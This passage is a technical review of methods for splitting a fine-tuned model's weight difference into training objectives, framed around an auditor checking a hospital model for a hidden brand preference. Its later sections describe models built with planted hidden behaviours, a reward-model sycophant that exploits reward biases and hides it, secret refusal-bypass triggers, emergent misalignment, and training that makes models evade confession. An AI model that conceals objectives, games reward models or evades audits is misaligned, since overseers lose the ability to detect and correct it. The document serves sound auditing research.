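where L is the greatest curvature of the loss. Doubling both task vectors quadruples the bound. This fits the finding that high learning rates harm merges, since they tend to move the weights farther.

### Trimming and voting on signs

*TIES-Merging* (2023) proposed a popular remedy for small, noisy changes and conflicting signs. As *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes it, the method first sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining entries, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the entries with that sign. Finally, it scales the merged change by λ as before.

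Here is the procedure for a model with four weights, keeping the two largest entries of each task vector:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Politeness | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Brand | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Plain sum | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| TIES, before scaling | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At weight 3, trimming removes the brand's −0.1. The remaining entries, 0.6 for medicine and −0.4 for politeness, have a positive total, so TIES keeps the medical change in full and discards the politeness change. Plain addition nearly cancels the two changes.

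In Jung and colleagues' experiments, TIES raised the accuracy of the eight-task merge from 70.6% to 74.5%. It made almost no difference with fourteen tasks and added about two points with twenty.

TIES makes a merge harder to separate into its task vectors. Subtracting the politeness vector from the plain sum leaves exactly the sum of the medicine and brand vectors, but subtracting it from the TIES result would raise weight 3 from 0.6 to 1.0, even though politeness contributed nothing to that weight in the merge. To undo the merge, an auditor who knew all three task vectors would also need to know which merging method the supplier had used.

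### Task vectors as mixtures

Voting on signs handles each weight separately, but a skill usually involves many weights together. Some recent methods treat a task vector as a mixture of capabilities, several of which it shares with other tasks. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, from 2025, divides vectors into shared and unique components. Zhang and colleagues compare this mixture to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

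On this view, the vectors for mathematics and code might both contain a component for working step by step. Making them orthogonal would damage that component in at least one vector, and adding them would count it twice. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrite each task vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They treat shared entries differently from task-specific ones, then convert the result back into weights. To save computation, they do this only in the layers where small random changes affect the loss most.

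The tests covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge. In a difficult merge of all four on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method improved on the best competing method by 2.78%. This gain is only weak evidence that the dictionary captures shared capabilities, because shortening the combined update can by itself improve a merge.

### Merging what people have published

Researchers usually test merging on tasks that are easy to tell apart, but the models people upload to public sites are less neatly divided by task. For *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) collected twelve published fine-tunes of each of four base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B). They merged random groups of two to twelve fine-tunes with six methods and tested the results on sixteen standard benchmarks.

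The table shows the average change in accuracy from the base models, in percentage points:

| Method | 2 fine-tunes | 6 fine-tunes | 12 fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

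Model Stock moves the base model part of the way towards the average of the fine-tunes. The last three methods in the table change singular values or singular vectors. TSV-Merge makes the main directions of different updates orthogonal, Iso-C gives all directions of the combined update equal strength, and Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker directions.

Plain task arithmetic was the only method that gave reliable gains. Every one of its merges of six or more fine-tunes beat the base model, even though only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes did. Hitit and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which keeps the merged model close to the base when the updates are diverse. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights farther, often several times as far, and larger shifts coincided with worse scores. TIES stayed close to the base, but the team had scaled its updates by only 0.1, so its small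 effect is unsurprising.

Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best individual fine-tune for three of the four base models. That comparison is doubtful because, in their figures, 75% of the individual Qwen3-4B fine-tunes score higher than the one treated as the best. The comparison with the base models doesn't have this problem.

A one-point gain in general ability is weak evidence that the separate objectives survived. The twelve fine-tunes of Llama 3.2 3B included one trained for safety and another altered to stop refusing requests. None of the sixteen benchmarks measures refusals, so a merge of these two could have scored well whether it kept the first model's behavior, the second's, or an unpredictable mixture of both.

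Fine-tunes for clearly separate subjects were easier to merge. When Hitit and colleagues combined mathematics models with medical models, the merged model did almost as well in each subject as merges of only that subject's models. The hospital's case falls between these extremes, because medicine and politeness are different skills but apply to the same conversations.

### Getting the experts back

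Even a merge that performs badly may contain information about its parts. Jung and colleagues used this idea to recover the experts. Their method, ReTeX, starts from the average of the experts' weights and learns a separate correction for each task. It also runs 64 example inputs per task through the merged model beforehand and stores only a compact summary of their features. For each new input, ReTeX compares the input's features with these summaries to predict its task, then adds that task's correction to the weights.

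The recovered models were nearly as good as the original experts. They averaged 92.2% on eight image tasks, compared with 92.9% for the experts, and 89.8% on twenty tasks, compared with 91.4%. Across image and language tasks, the paper reports that the recovered models kept over 95% of the experts' performance.

The language results are harder to interpret. The recovered T5 model scored 95.0% on Winogrande, where the expert scored 74.7%, and 48.0% on WSC, a similar test, where the expert scored 79.2%. Training only pushed the recovered weights towards the expert's, so a gain of 20 points does not indicate accurate recovery. The average of 97.5% across the seven tasks partly depends on that gain.

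ReTeX learns its corrections from the experts themselves. For a randomly chosen task t, training minimises

‖θ(merged) + β(t) − θ(t)‖²

where β(t) is the correction and θ(t) the expert's weights. The process needs no correct answers from the original training data, but it does need a complete copy of every expert.

The corrections also contain most of what they appear to recover. For an average of T experts, the perfect correction is the expert's task vector minus the mean of all the task vectors. If the task vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the squared length of this correction is 1 − 1/T times that of the task vector. The correction must therefore supply seven eighths of the squared length with eight tasks and 95% with twenty, so the merged model contributes very little. ReTeX saves space because the corrections have a low rank and share one of their two factors across tasks, so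 it compresses existing experts.

Jung and colleagues also left two tasks out of both the merge and the training of the corrections. Starting from the averaged model, a version of ReTeX that blends the corrections for known tasks raised accuracy on the two omitted tasks from 57.8% to 63.4%. It reached 90.4% on the six known tasks. The blended corrections helped somewhat with unfamiliar tasks but could not reproduce the experts for those tasks.

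The hospital's auditor has only the finished model and no experts to learn from. An auditor who suspects a brand preference could test for it by fine-tuning the base model to have one, subtracting the resulting vector from the hospital's model, and checking whether the recommendations change while the medical answers stay sound. This test would be useful, but the auditor could not arrive at the suspicion through merging, because every merge starts from parts that somebody has already trained and named.

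## Splitting a weight difference with the help of reference models

Suitable reference models can help an auditor split the hospital's weight difference. They can be public models with documented training, or models that the auditor trains for the purpose. The split is easiest when the supplier built the model by merging others, because those others exist somewhere as separate models.

### Finding the ingredients of a merge

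Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, estimate which models went into a merge and in what proportions. They fit the merged model's weights y as a weighted sum of the candidates' weights. A direct fit fails because fine-tunes of one base model have almost identical weights, with cosines of 0.99 or more, so many different sets of shares fit about equally well. If the shares must add up to one, however, the base model x₀ can be subtracted from both sides:

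y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

The left side is now the weight difference and the terms on the right are task vectors, so this is the least-squares fit described earlier. It works well when the task vectors are nearly orthogonal.

The fit requires only a sample of the weights. The tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from a matrix, at the same positions in every model, which reduces the download from 15 gigabytes to between 100 and 300 megabytes. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. For another, whose proportions varied by layer, the estimates correlated with the published values at 0.999.

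Merges made with TIES may be harder to split, since they are not exact weighted sums of the task vectors. On two TIES merges, *Stemma*, a research prototype with a similar method, found on average only 58% of the parents, and its estimated shares were off by 0.13. Two merges are too few to show whether TIES merges are harder to split in general.

Further training also makes a merge harder to detect. Bin Adil and Aamir measure how much the unexplained part of the fit shrinks when they allow several parents instead of the best single one. An exact merge scores about 1, and a merge that was later fine-tuned scores about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune that is merely related to one of the candidates scores about 0.25, not far below the cut-off of 0.30.

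If the supplier merged two public models with a private one trained to promote the brand, most of the private model's task vector would end up in the residual, because it would be missing from the candidates and nearly orthogonal to them. The auditor could add the residual to the base model and test the resulting model, but the residual would also contain weight changes from any fine-tuning after the merge.

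Lineage recovery identifies a model's ancestors rather than its training objectives. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* takes a collection of models and uses their weights to work out which pairs are directly related and which model in each pair came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) can show that a merged model descends from the base its ingredients share, but does not identify the ingredients. An auditor needs lineage recovery if the supplier hasn't disclosed the base model, because the weight difference can't be computed without it. Even with a complete list of ingredients, the auditor can tell what the training was for only if somebody has documented how each ingredient was trained.

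### Estimating the mix of training data

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions of each kind of data in a fine-tuning mixture, because training on them jointly doesn't produce separate weight changes to recover. It constructs 15 intermediate models on the straight line between the base and fine-tuned weights. At each one, it calculates how strongly training on examples from each category would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model. A small neural network then converts these measurements into estimated proportions. The team trained this network on the same measurements from reference models that they had fine-tuned on known mixtures.

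The team tested this on GPT-2 and BERT, two small language models, using the classes of four text datasets as categories, including news topics and review star ratings. The best version's estimates of each class's share were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares would have been off by 15.4 points, so the error for GPT-2 was only about a third lower.

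The auditor must list the categories in advance and have examples of each. To estimate how much of the hospital model's training data promoted the brand, the auditor would need examples of both promotional and honest medical answers. An objective's share of the data can also differ greatly from its share of the resulting skill, as the experiments with joint training showed.

### Shared and unique parts

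Reference models learn more than the objective they are meant to represent. For example, medical training and politeness training may both teach a model to answer in full sentences. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* tries to separate what tasks teach in common from what is specific to each.

The method treats each weight matrix separately. An SVD of each task's update gives the directions in the layer's output that the update changes. If the columns of U are these directions, then P = UUᵀ is a projection, which keeps any part of a vector that lies along them and removes the rest. The method multiplies the projections of all the tasks together. A direction that every update can change passes through the product intact, with an eigenvalue of 1, while one that is orthogonal to some update's directions disappears. Exact matches are rare in practice, so the method counts every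 direction with an eigenvalue above 0.85 as shared. For two updates, this means that their closest matching directions are within about 23 degrees of each other. If the columns of Z are the shared directions, each task vector splits into

τ(shared) = ZZᵀτ and τ(unique) = τ − ZZᵀτ

Suppose a layer has three outputs, and the medical update changes outputs 1 and 2 while the politeness update changes outputs 1 and 3. The shared direction is output 1, and the shared part of each update is whatever it does to that output. The two updates might still respond to different inputs or change output 1 in opposite ways, so a shared direction means only that they affect the same output, not that they learned the same thing. The updates must also have low rank or first be reduced to their main directions. If an update changes a square matrix in every direction, its projection removes nothing and can't separate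 shared directions from unique ones.

In a simulation, the method recovered all 100 shared directions that the team had built into two matrices. With moderate noise, the recovered directions were on average less than 30 degrees from the true ones.

The team then used the method to make Llama 2 7B produce less toxic text. They fine-tuned the model on toxic text, removed from the resulting task vector everything it shared with a pool of other public fine-tunes, and subtracted the rest from the original model. The pool included models trained on physics, clinical notes and the Roman Empire.

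| Model | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Average score on four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 35.9 |
| Whole toxic vector subtracted | 73.1 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 34.2 |

With a larger pool of reference models, stronger subtraction hurt scores on the general tests less. Raising the threshold left more shared directions in the "unique" part, so subtraction hurt those scores more. With the threshold lowered to 0.8, subtraction removed less toxicity. The boundary between shared and unique directions therefore depends partly on a threshold that the team chose because it gave good results.

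Shared parts can be useful in themselves. For each of ten image datasets, the team tried to improve a CLIP model using only task vectors from the other datasets, with coefficients fitted to the target dataset. Average accuracy rose from 46.7% to 58.3% with whole task vectors, 61.5% with only the shared parts and 55.3% with only the unique parts, so the shared parts evidently transferred best.

An auditor looking for a hidden objective would usually examine the unique part. This could fail if the references came from the same supplier, because a brand preference present in all of them would count as shared. Another weakness is that a single task can account for most of the change along a shared direction. *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026) addresses this by measuring how unevenly the tasks contribute to each shared direction and treating directions dominated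 by one task separately. Its method is designed for building better merged models, so it does not identify what the directions represent.

### Crossing tasks with conditions

The auditor can get more from reference models by choosing their training systematically. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Arithmetic*, did this with robot controllers, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained a separate update for each combination of four tasks and four domains, such as different camera positions, which gave 16 updates in all. They then asked whether each update is roughly a sum:

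Δ(task, domain) ≈ common part + task part + domain part

Suppose the task parts average to zero across the four tasks, and the domain parts across the four domains. Any nonzero average can go into the common part. Averaging one task's updates over all four domains then cancels the domain parts and leaves the common part plus that task's part. Averaging one domain's updates over all four tasks similarly isolates the domain. The estimate for any combination is

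(task average) + (domain average) − (average of all 16)

The subtraction is necessary because both of the first two averages contain the common part.

Kang and colleagues found that this estimate aligned better with the actual updates than any of the three averages alone. That comparison is less informative than it seems, because the averages include the update being estimated. Each update makes up 7/16 of its own estimate. Even 16 equally long, mutually orthogonal updates would have an alignment of 0.66 with their additive estimates, compared with 0.50 for the task or domain average and 0.25 for the overall average. A stricter test would be to predict one combination's update from the other 15.

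Direct comparisons between the updates avoid this problem. Updates for the same task in different domains were strongly aligned. Updates for different tasks in the same domain were only slightly more aligned than updates that shared neither, so the updates do seem to have a small domain part.

The practical test was more convincing. A robot controller that has learned many tasks often fails when the camera moves. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned it on a few demonstrations from the new camera position and, separately, on demonstrations of the same tasks from the old position. Subtracting the second update from the first should cancel the tasks and leave the change of camera:

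Δ(task, new camera) − Δ(task, old camera) ≈ domain part(new) − domain part(old)

They added this difference to the original controller and tested it on 40 simulated tasks, most of which had no demonstration from the new position. With three new camera positions, the average success rate rose from 54.5% to 78.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new demonstrations lowered the original rate to 31.5%, apparently because the update mostly encoded the demonstrated tasks. Two refinements to the method, which discard poorly matched directions and scale down poorly matched layers, raised its success rate only from 78.1% to 79.1%. On a real robot, one demonstration of stacking cubes from a new position raised success across five tasks from 43.3% to 81.7%, with 12 attempts per task.

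The separation is still approximate. Kang and colleagues added the task and domain averages to the original controller and measured how much its internal processing of text and images changed. The task average had more effect on text and the domain average more effect on images, as expected, but the differences were only 8% and 3%. The subtraction also worked less well when the two demonstrations showed different tasks.

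The earlier experiment with Amazon and Yelp reviews used the same idea, with two sites and two objectives. The hospital's auditor could train reference models on honest and brand-promoting answers in several medical specialities, then subtract the honest update from the promotional one in each speciality. Averaging the results should give a brand direction that depends little on topic. But if the brand objective works differently in each speciality, the average will miss those differences. The auditor must also suspect brand promotion beforehand to know which models to train.

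### Separating instruction-following layer by layer

Most specialist models start from a model already trained to follow instructions, and the specialist training often reinforces that ability. In *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) try to remove this reinforcement from the task vector, which is the weight change from the instruction-following model to the specialist. For each layer, they calculate how the weights of both models differ from those of the original pre-trained model. If the two differences have a high cosine similarity, they treat the layer as mostly concerned with instruction-following and shrink or delete the task vector in that layer.

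Chen and colleagues merged an uncensored model, a mathematics model and a coding model built on Gemma 2 9B. Compared with plain task arithmetic, their layer-wise method lowered perplexity on ordinary text from 11.9 to 10.4 and raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3% on mathematics and from 61.6% to 62.8% on code. This merge used a large coefficient, 1.5, for the uncensored model. When all three coefficients were 0.5, perplexity was 10.35 with plain task arithmetic and 10.29 with the layer-wise method, so much of the original advantage may have come from shrinking an oversized update.

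The cosine is also a doubtful measure of what a layer does. The specialist's total change is the instruction change plus the task vector, so the two changes being compared share a large component by construction. If the task vector is orthogonal to the instruction change and r times as long, their cosine is

1 / √(1 + r²)

This depends only on relative length, so a cosine above 0.95 means that the task vector is less than a third as long as the instruction change in that layer, whatever effect the task vector has.

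That could explain a result from Chen and colleagues, who subtracted the uncensored model's task vector only in layers with a cosine below 0.95 to make models refuse more harmful requests. Only about 10% of layers met this threshold, yet subtracting the vector in those layers reduced harmful answers more than subtracting the whole vector did. For a German-language model, the harm score fell from 3.60 to 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. The selected layers may simply be those that the uncensored training changed most. Finding them is useful for editing, but it doesn't separate objectives that changed the same layers, as medicine and politeness probably would in the hospital's model.

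### Subtracting what other models already explain

Reference models can also help an auditor who has no particular objective in mind, by showing what is normal. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) do this by splitting a model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on while it processes text, rather than its weight difference.

They first train a dictionary of 65,536 entries on the activations of four well-known language models, which serve as references. Each entry represents a pattern that tends to occur in text, such as talk of robots or requests for illegal help, and only a few entries are active at a time. For a new model, they fit a linear map that predicts its activations from the dictionary entries active in the four reference models. They then train a second, smaller dictionary on the residual, the part of the activations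 that the map fails to predict, to describe what the reference models don't explain.

To test this, Wu and Che used LoRA adapters to plant each of three objectives in versions of Mistral and Qwen, two families of models that anyone can download. The objectives were promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the entries in the residual dictionary by how much more active they were in answers to prompts that brought out the objective than in answers to ordinary prompts. An entry related to the planted objective came first in every run. On Mistral, the first relevant entry ranked 12th on average in a dictionary trained on the new model alone, and 9th in one trained on the new model and a single reference model.

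Wu and Che tested the three objectives one at a time. Each had its own adapter, linear map and residual dictionary, so no dictionary had to separate two planted objectives. The prompts also made the search much easier, because an auditor who already knows which questions bring out the dessert promotion could discover it by reading the answers. For the hospital's model, choosing the right questions may be the hardest part.

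When Wu and Che suppressed the six highest-ranked directions while the model wrote its answers, the planted behaviour disappeared completely at the strongest setting. The behaviour was absent from answers to ordinary prompts both before and after the suppression, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the model lost other abilities. Wu and Che say the intervention can make answers generic.

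The residual also contains differences unrelated to the fine-tuning under study. Even when Qwen had no planted objective, the residual included patterns related to emergency powers and restrictions on the media. Those patterns may reflect how Qwen's original training differed from that of the four reference models. An auditor who has the hospital's base model could compare activations with that model instead, to exclude what was there before fine-tuning. In either case, an objective that the reference models share will not stand out.

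### Does a behaviour have one removable part?

All these methods would be most useful if a behaviour corresponded to a particular part of the weight difference, which the auditor could then remove. Emergent misalignment is a demanding test of that idea. It occurs when training on a narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

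Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same text through the model twice, first after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and then after one that described the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four domains and found that the main directions of these differences overlapped far more than chance would predict. Together, these directions form what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

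Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow harmful data while blocking this subspace in one of two ways. The first method removed the subspace from the activations at every training step. The second removed it only from the gradients, so that the weights being trained could not change in those directions.

| Training | Broadly misaligned answers | Score for the narrow trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|
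| Normal, compared with the activation method | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Normal, compared with the gradient method | 26.7% | 0.902 |
| Subspace removed from weight gradients | 26.6% | 0.819 |

Removing a random subspace of the same dimension from the activations left misalignment at 27.5%, so the persona subspace did matter. But blocking it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf notes that this collapse is partly built into the measurement, because both scores depend on the same judge's alignment ratings, and anything that makes all answers look better will lower both. It therefore remains unclear whether the broad and narrow behaviours can be separated.

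A short calculation suggests why the gradient method had no effect. Let v be a blocked direction, W a weight matrix that writes to it, and x the matrix's input. Blocking the gradient ensures that vᵀΔW = 0, but training can still change the input by Δx through earlier layers. The output along v is then

vᵀ(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) = vᵀWx + vᵀWΔx

The last term can be large because the original weights W already write to the persona direction, and training only has to change their inputs so that they do so more often. Removing the direction from the activations also prevents this, since it works regardless of which weights produced the output. Nadaf doesn't test this explanation, and the two methods also trained different matrices, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

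This is a problem for any split that starts from a behaviour's direction in the activations and looks for the matching part of Δ. In three published models with emergent misalignment, only 0.3% of the weight difference's size lay in Nadaf's persona subspace, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. In another test, Nadaf removed the subspace from the weights that write to it, then added the persona directions to the model's activations. The edited model became misaligned at the same dose as the unedited one, and about 97% of the directions Nadaf had tried to clear were again present in its activations.

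The behaviour may therefore depend more on the base model than on any separate part of Δ. When Nadaf added the persona directions to the activations of the original model, which had never had harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. Fine-tuning may only need to activate something that pre-training and instruction training had already built. If so, Δ contains the trigger but not the whole behaviour, and adding up its parts would not show where the behaviour comes from.

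A removable part could still exist in some other set of weight directions. Nadaf's edits after training all used the same translation from activations to weights, and the directions it produced overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as expected by chance. The harmful updates were concentrated in a different set of weight directions. Preventing training from changing those directions reduced a measure of misalignment by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, but the model also became much worse at portraying a bad character on request. Nobody has yet tried removing those directions after training, and all the measurements come from a single model.

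Reference models for each kind of harmful data did not settle how the effects combine, either. Nadaf trained one adapter on bad data from four domains, and four more adapters on one domain each. The joint adapter raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2, and the sum of the four separate ones raised it by 115.6. But the joint adapter also raised the log-probability of well-behaved answers more than the sum did, so it had a smaller effect on the gap between the two kinds of answer.

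If training on falsified prescriptions had made the hospital's model reckless about other subjects, the auditor might find a direction for recklessness in its activations but still have nothing useful to subtract from its weights. Suppressing that direction while the model runs might help somewhat. In Nadaf's test on an already misaligned model, this removed about 36% of the misaligned answers.

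## Splitting a weight or output difference with no references

An auditor who has the hospital's model and its base model, but no reference models, has to separate the training objectives using only the difference between the two. Researchers test methods for this on models with planted behaviour, because they need to know the right answer to score a guess. How they build those models strongly affects the scores.

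### Models built for auditing practice

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of their 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but behave normally with everyone else. The team used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models to conceal it, which makes four versions of each behaviour.

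Half of the models learned to imitate the assistant in example transcripts, 3,000 in which it shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents reporting that a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour in tests. During an audit, the model's standing instructions identify it as PRISM-4, and it acts as the documents describe. The documents teach a model to describe the behaviour as well as perform it, while the transcripts only teach it to perform the behaviour.

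Many of these models confessed when asked. To stop this, the team used an automated questioner to extract confessions and a second model to rewrite the answers so that they revealed nothing. The team then trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers. It trained the others to avoid the original confessions as well, which made them harder to audit.

As described earlier, each finished model contains the sum of a behaviour adapter and a concealment adapter. For each matrix, the weight difference is therefore exactly

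Δ = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

where B₁A₁ comes from the behaviour training and B₂A₂ from the concealment training, so a correct split of the weights exists.

A second test model, the reward-model sycophant, has a longer list of behaviours. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public copy of a model that four human teams had investigated earlier that year. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. The sycophant first learned from synthetic documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as giving higher scores to any recipe with chocolate and to numbers with needless decimal places. It then learned to prefer answers that exploit these biases, and finally to hide what it was doing. Each stage had its own adapter of rank 256, and the finished model contains the sum of all three.

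It isn't obvious how many objectives this model has. Its designers intended one, pleasing reward models, with the 52 biases as ways of pursuing it. The concealment fits that objective too, because one of the biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training may have shaped the model's behaviour. The replication found some evidence of a common mechanism, because one pattern in the model's activations appeared when it exploited many different biases. However, in the original Llama model the same pattern also appeared in text about chemistry and technology. A method that returned 52 separate parts, one for each bias, would have listed the model's behaviours but missed the objective that connects them.

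### Keeping only the largest part

SVD rank truncation (2026) is a simple attempt at blind splitting. The auditor keeps only the largest rank-one part, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, of each matrix in the weight difference, adds these parts to the base model, and questions the resulting model.

The researchers who proposed the method got the idea from the stable rank of the *AuditBench* adapters. The ordinary rank counts every part of a matrix equally, however small. The stable rank takes their sizes into account:

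stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has rank 3 but a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2. The largest part's share of the squared length is one divided by the stable rank, which is 82% here. Most matrices in the adapters had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so their largest part made up at least half of the squared length, even though the behaviour adapter alone could use up to 64 directions per matrix.

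The researchers hypothesised that the largest part holds the planted behaviour and the smaller parts hold the concealment. They call this speculative and unverified, and they know of no strong theoretical reason why training should separate two behaviours this way. SVD can just as easily return blends, as the earlier example with two overlapping updates showed.

In a test of the method, each truncated model answered 15 general questions that invited it to admit to unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an audit succeeded if at least one guess was right. The success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents and 18–38% for models trained on transcripts. One success was a model that praises Anthropic researchers. With its full adapter, it gave a vague answer about hedging too much, but after truncation it admitted that it might be too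 agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

The gap between the two groups may have little to do with how well the method split the weights. Before any concealment training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained models 10.5%. Removing the concealment perfectly would only return the models to those rates, so a poor score on a transcript-trained model doesn't show that the split failed.

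The lower confession rate doesn't fully account for the gap either. If every answer had an independent 10.5% chance of containing a confession, 15 answers would include at least one 81% of the time. The actual success rate was much lower, so confessions probably came mainly from a few behaviours or questions, or truncation left some of the concealment in place. The researchers suspect that remaining concealment may be part of the reason, because the transcript-trained adapters had higher stable ranks. Truncation did well on behaviours that show in most conversations, such as deferring to users, and badly on those that appear only in special situations, such as hiding messages in synthetic training data.

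High scores on the document-trained models don't establish the hypothesis, because truncation could produce them just by damaging the concealment. Shrinking the whole adapter or deleting parts at random might do the same. The design of *AuditBench* makes it possible to check the hypothesis directly by measuring the largest part's cosine similarity to the behaviour adapter and to the concealment adapter, but the researchers don't report this comparison.

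The difference in the amount of training could also explain the scores. Sheshadri and colleagues trained for one pass over the data in batches of eight, so the documents got 5,000 steps and the transcripts got 750, at the same learning rate. The document adapters are therefore probably larger, which by itself would help SVD isolate them. If this is why truncation works, the hospital's auditor would mostly keep the effects of the long medical training and discard a brand preference learned in a short final stage.

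Questioning alone can also do well on the document-trained models. In *AuditBench*, an investigating agent using the best tool identified 83–87% of the behaviours planted with documents. The tool had another model write many opening passages for the audited model to continue, without any chat format. This required no access to the weights or the base model. The two experiments used different investigators and questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but these behaviours were evidently not very hard to bring out.

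The researchers also briefly tried truncation on the reward-model sycophant. The investigator could make only ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten of the 52 biases. It identified none with one part per matrix and three with either two or three parts. With three parts, it also began to suspect that reward models were involved. The researchers give no count for the full adapter, so it is unclear how much truncation helped.

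These results don't suggest that each part holds one bias. In the public replication, the learning rate was 40 times as high for the documents as for the two later stages, so the largest parts probably come from documents about all 52 biases together. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) likewise notes that the single direction in a rank-one adapter carries several meanings.

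### Directions further down the list

The informative direction may also be small. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. It runs ordinary text through the fine-tuned model, records the range of cosine similarities between the activations and each direction, and flags any later input whose similarity falls outside that range.

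One of their test models refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth largest in its matrix, so truncating to rank one would have deleted it. Across nine sets of models with such triggers, the method detected 93–100% of the triggered answers and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. It was less consistent on models trained to forget a subject, where it detected 36–95% of questions about that subject.

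Those tests show when a direction is active, which is easier than working out what it is for. Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for recognisable directions in versions of three widely used chat models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They found some related to solving mathematics problems, using emoji, Chinese ideological content and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data is public, so they could search it for the matching data.

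These chat models are closer to the hospital's case than most planted models are, because their makers trained them for many purposes at once. The results also show that a blind SVD of a real weight difference can give an auditor useful leads. But a recognisable direction may still mix several objectives, and one objective can be spread over many directions and layers. Emoji are a style and Midjourney prompts are a topic, and either could be a side effect of training for something else.

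Auditors of image generators face a similar problem, because people share adapters that add a particular person or style to a public model without always saying what is in them. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, search for a text prompt that reveals the content. For an input z, an adapter matrix changes the layer's output by a vector with squared length

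σ₁²(v₁ · z)² + σ₂²(v₂ · z)² + …

A prompt whose representation lies along the largest v directions therefore produces a strong response. The method scores many prompts by the strength of this response without generating images, then generates images only for the highest-scoring prompts.

This gives the auditor a verbal description of a direction in the weights, which SVD alone doesn't provide. However, Qiu and colleagues look for a single dominant concept. They assume that whatever most of the training examples share will affect the weights most, and they treat other changes as incidental. An uploader who mixed a few pictures of a real person into a large set of landscapes would probably escape notice.

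### Splitting the change in outputs

Diff Mining, from Kocher and colleagues, ignores the weights and compares what the two models predict. At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, which determines how likely that token is to come next. For a token v after the text x, the method calculates

Δᵛ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

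A positive value means fine-tuning raised the token's score. The text can be ordinary web pages, because fine-tuning often changes scores slightly even on unrelated subjects. A model trained on documents about cakes may give "cake" a slightly higher score in a sentence about football, though the increase is not nearly enough for the model to write it.

The simpler version of Diff Mining counts tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest taking the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts and recording the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position. The tokens recorded most often form a single list describing the whole fine-tune.

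To separate several influences, the other version uses non-negative matrix factorisation. It has three steps:

1. Build a table M with one row for each position in each text and one column for each token. Keep only the largest positive score changes in each row and set everything else to zero.
2. Find two smaller tables with no negative entries, W and H, such that M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a "topic", a list of tokens with weights, and each row of W gives the strength of every topic at one position.
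3. Read the tokens with the highest weights in each topic.

The auditor has to choose the number of topics.

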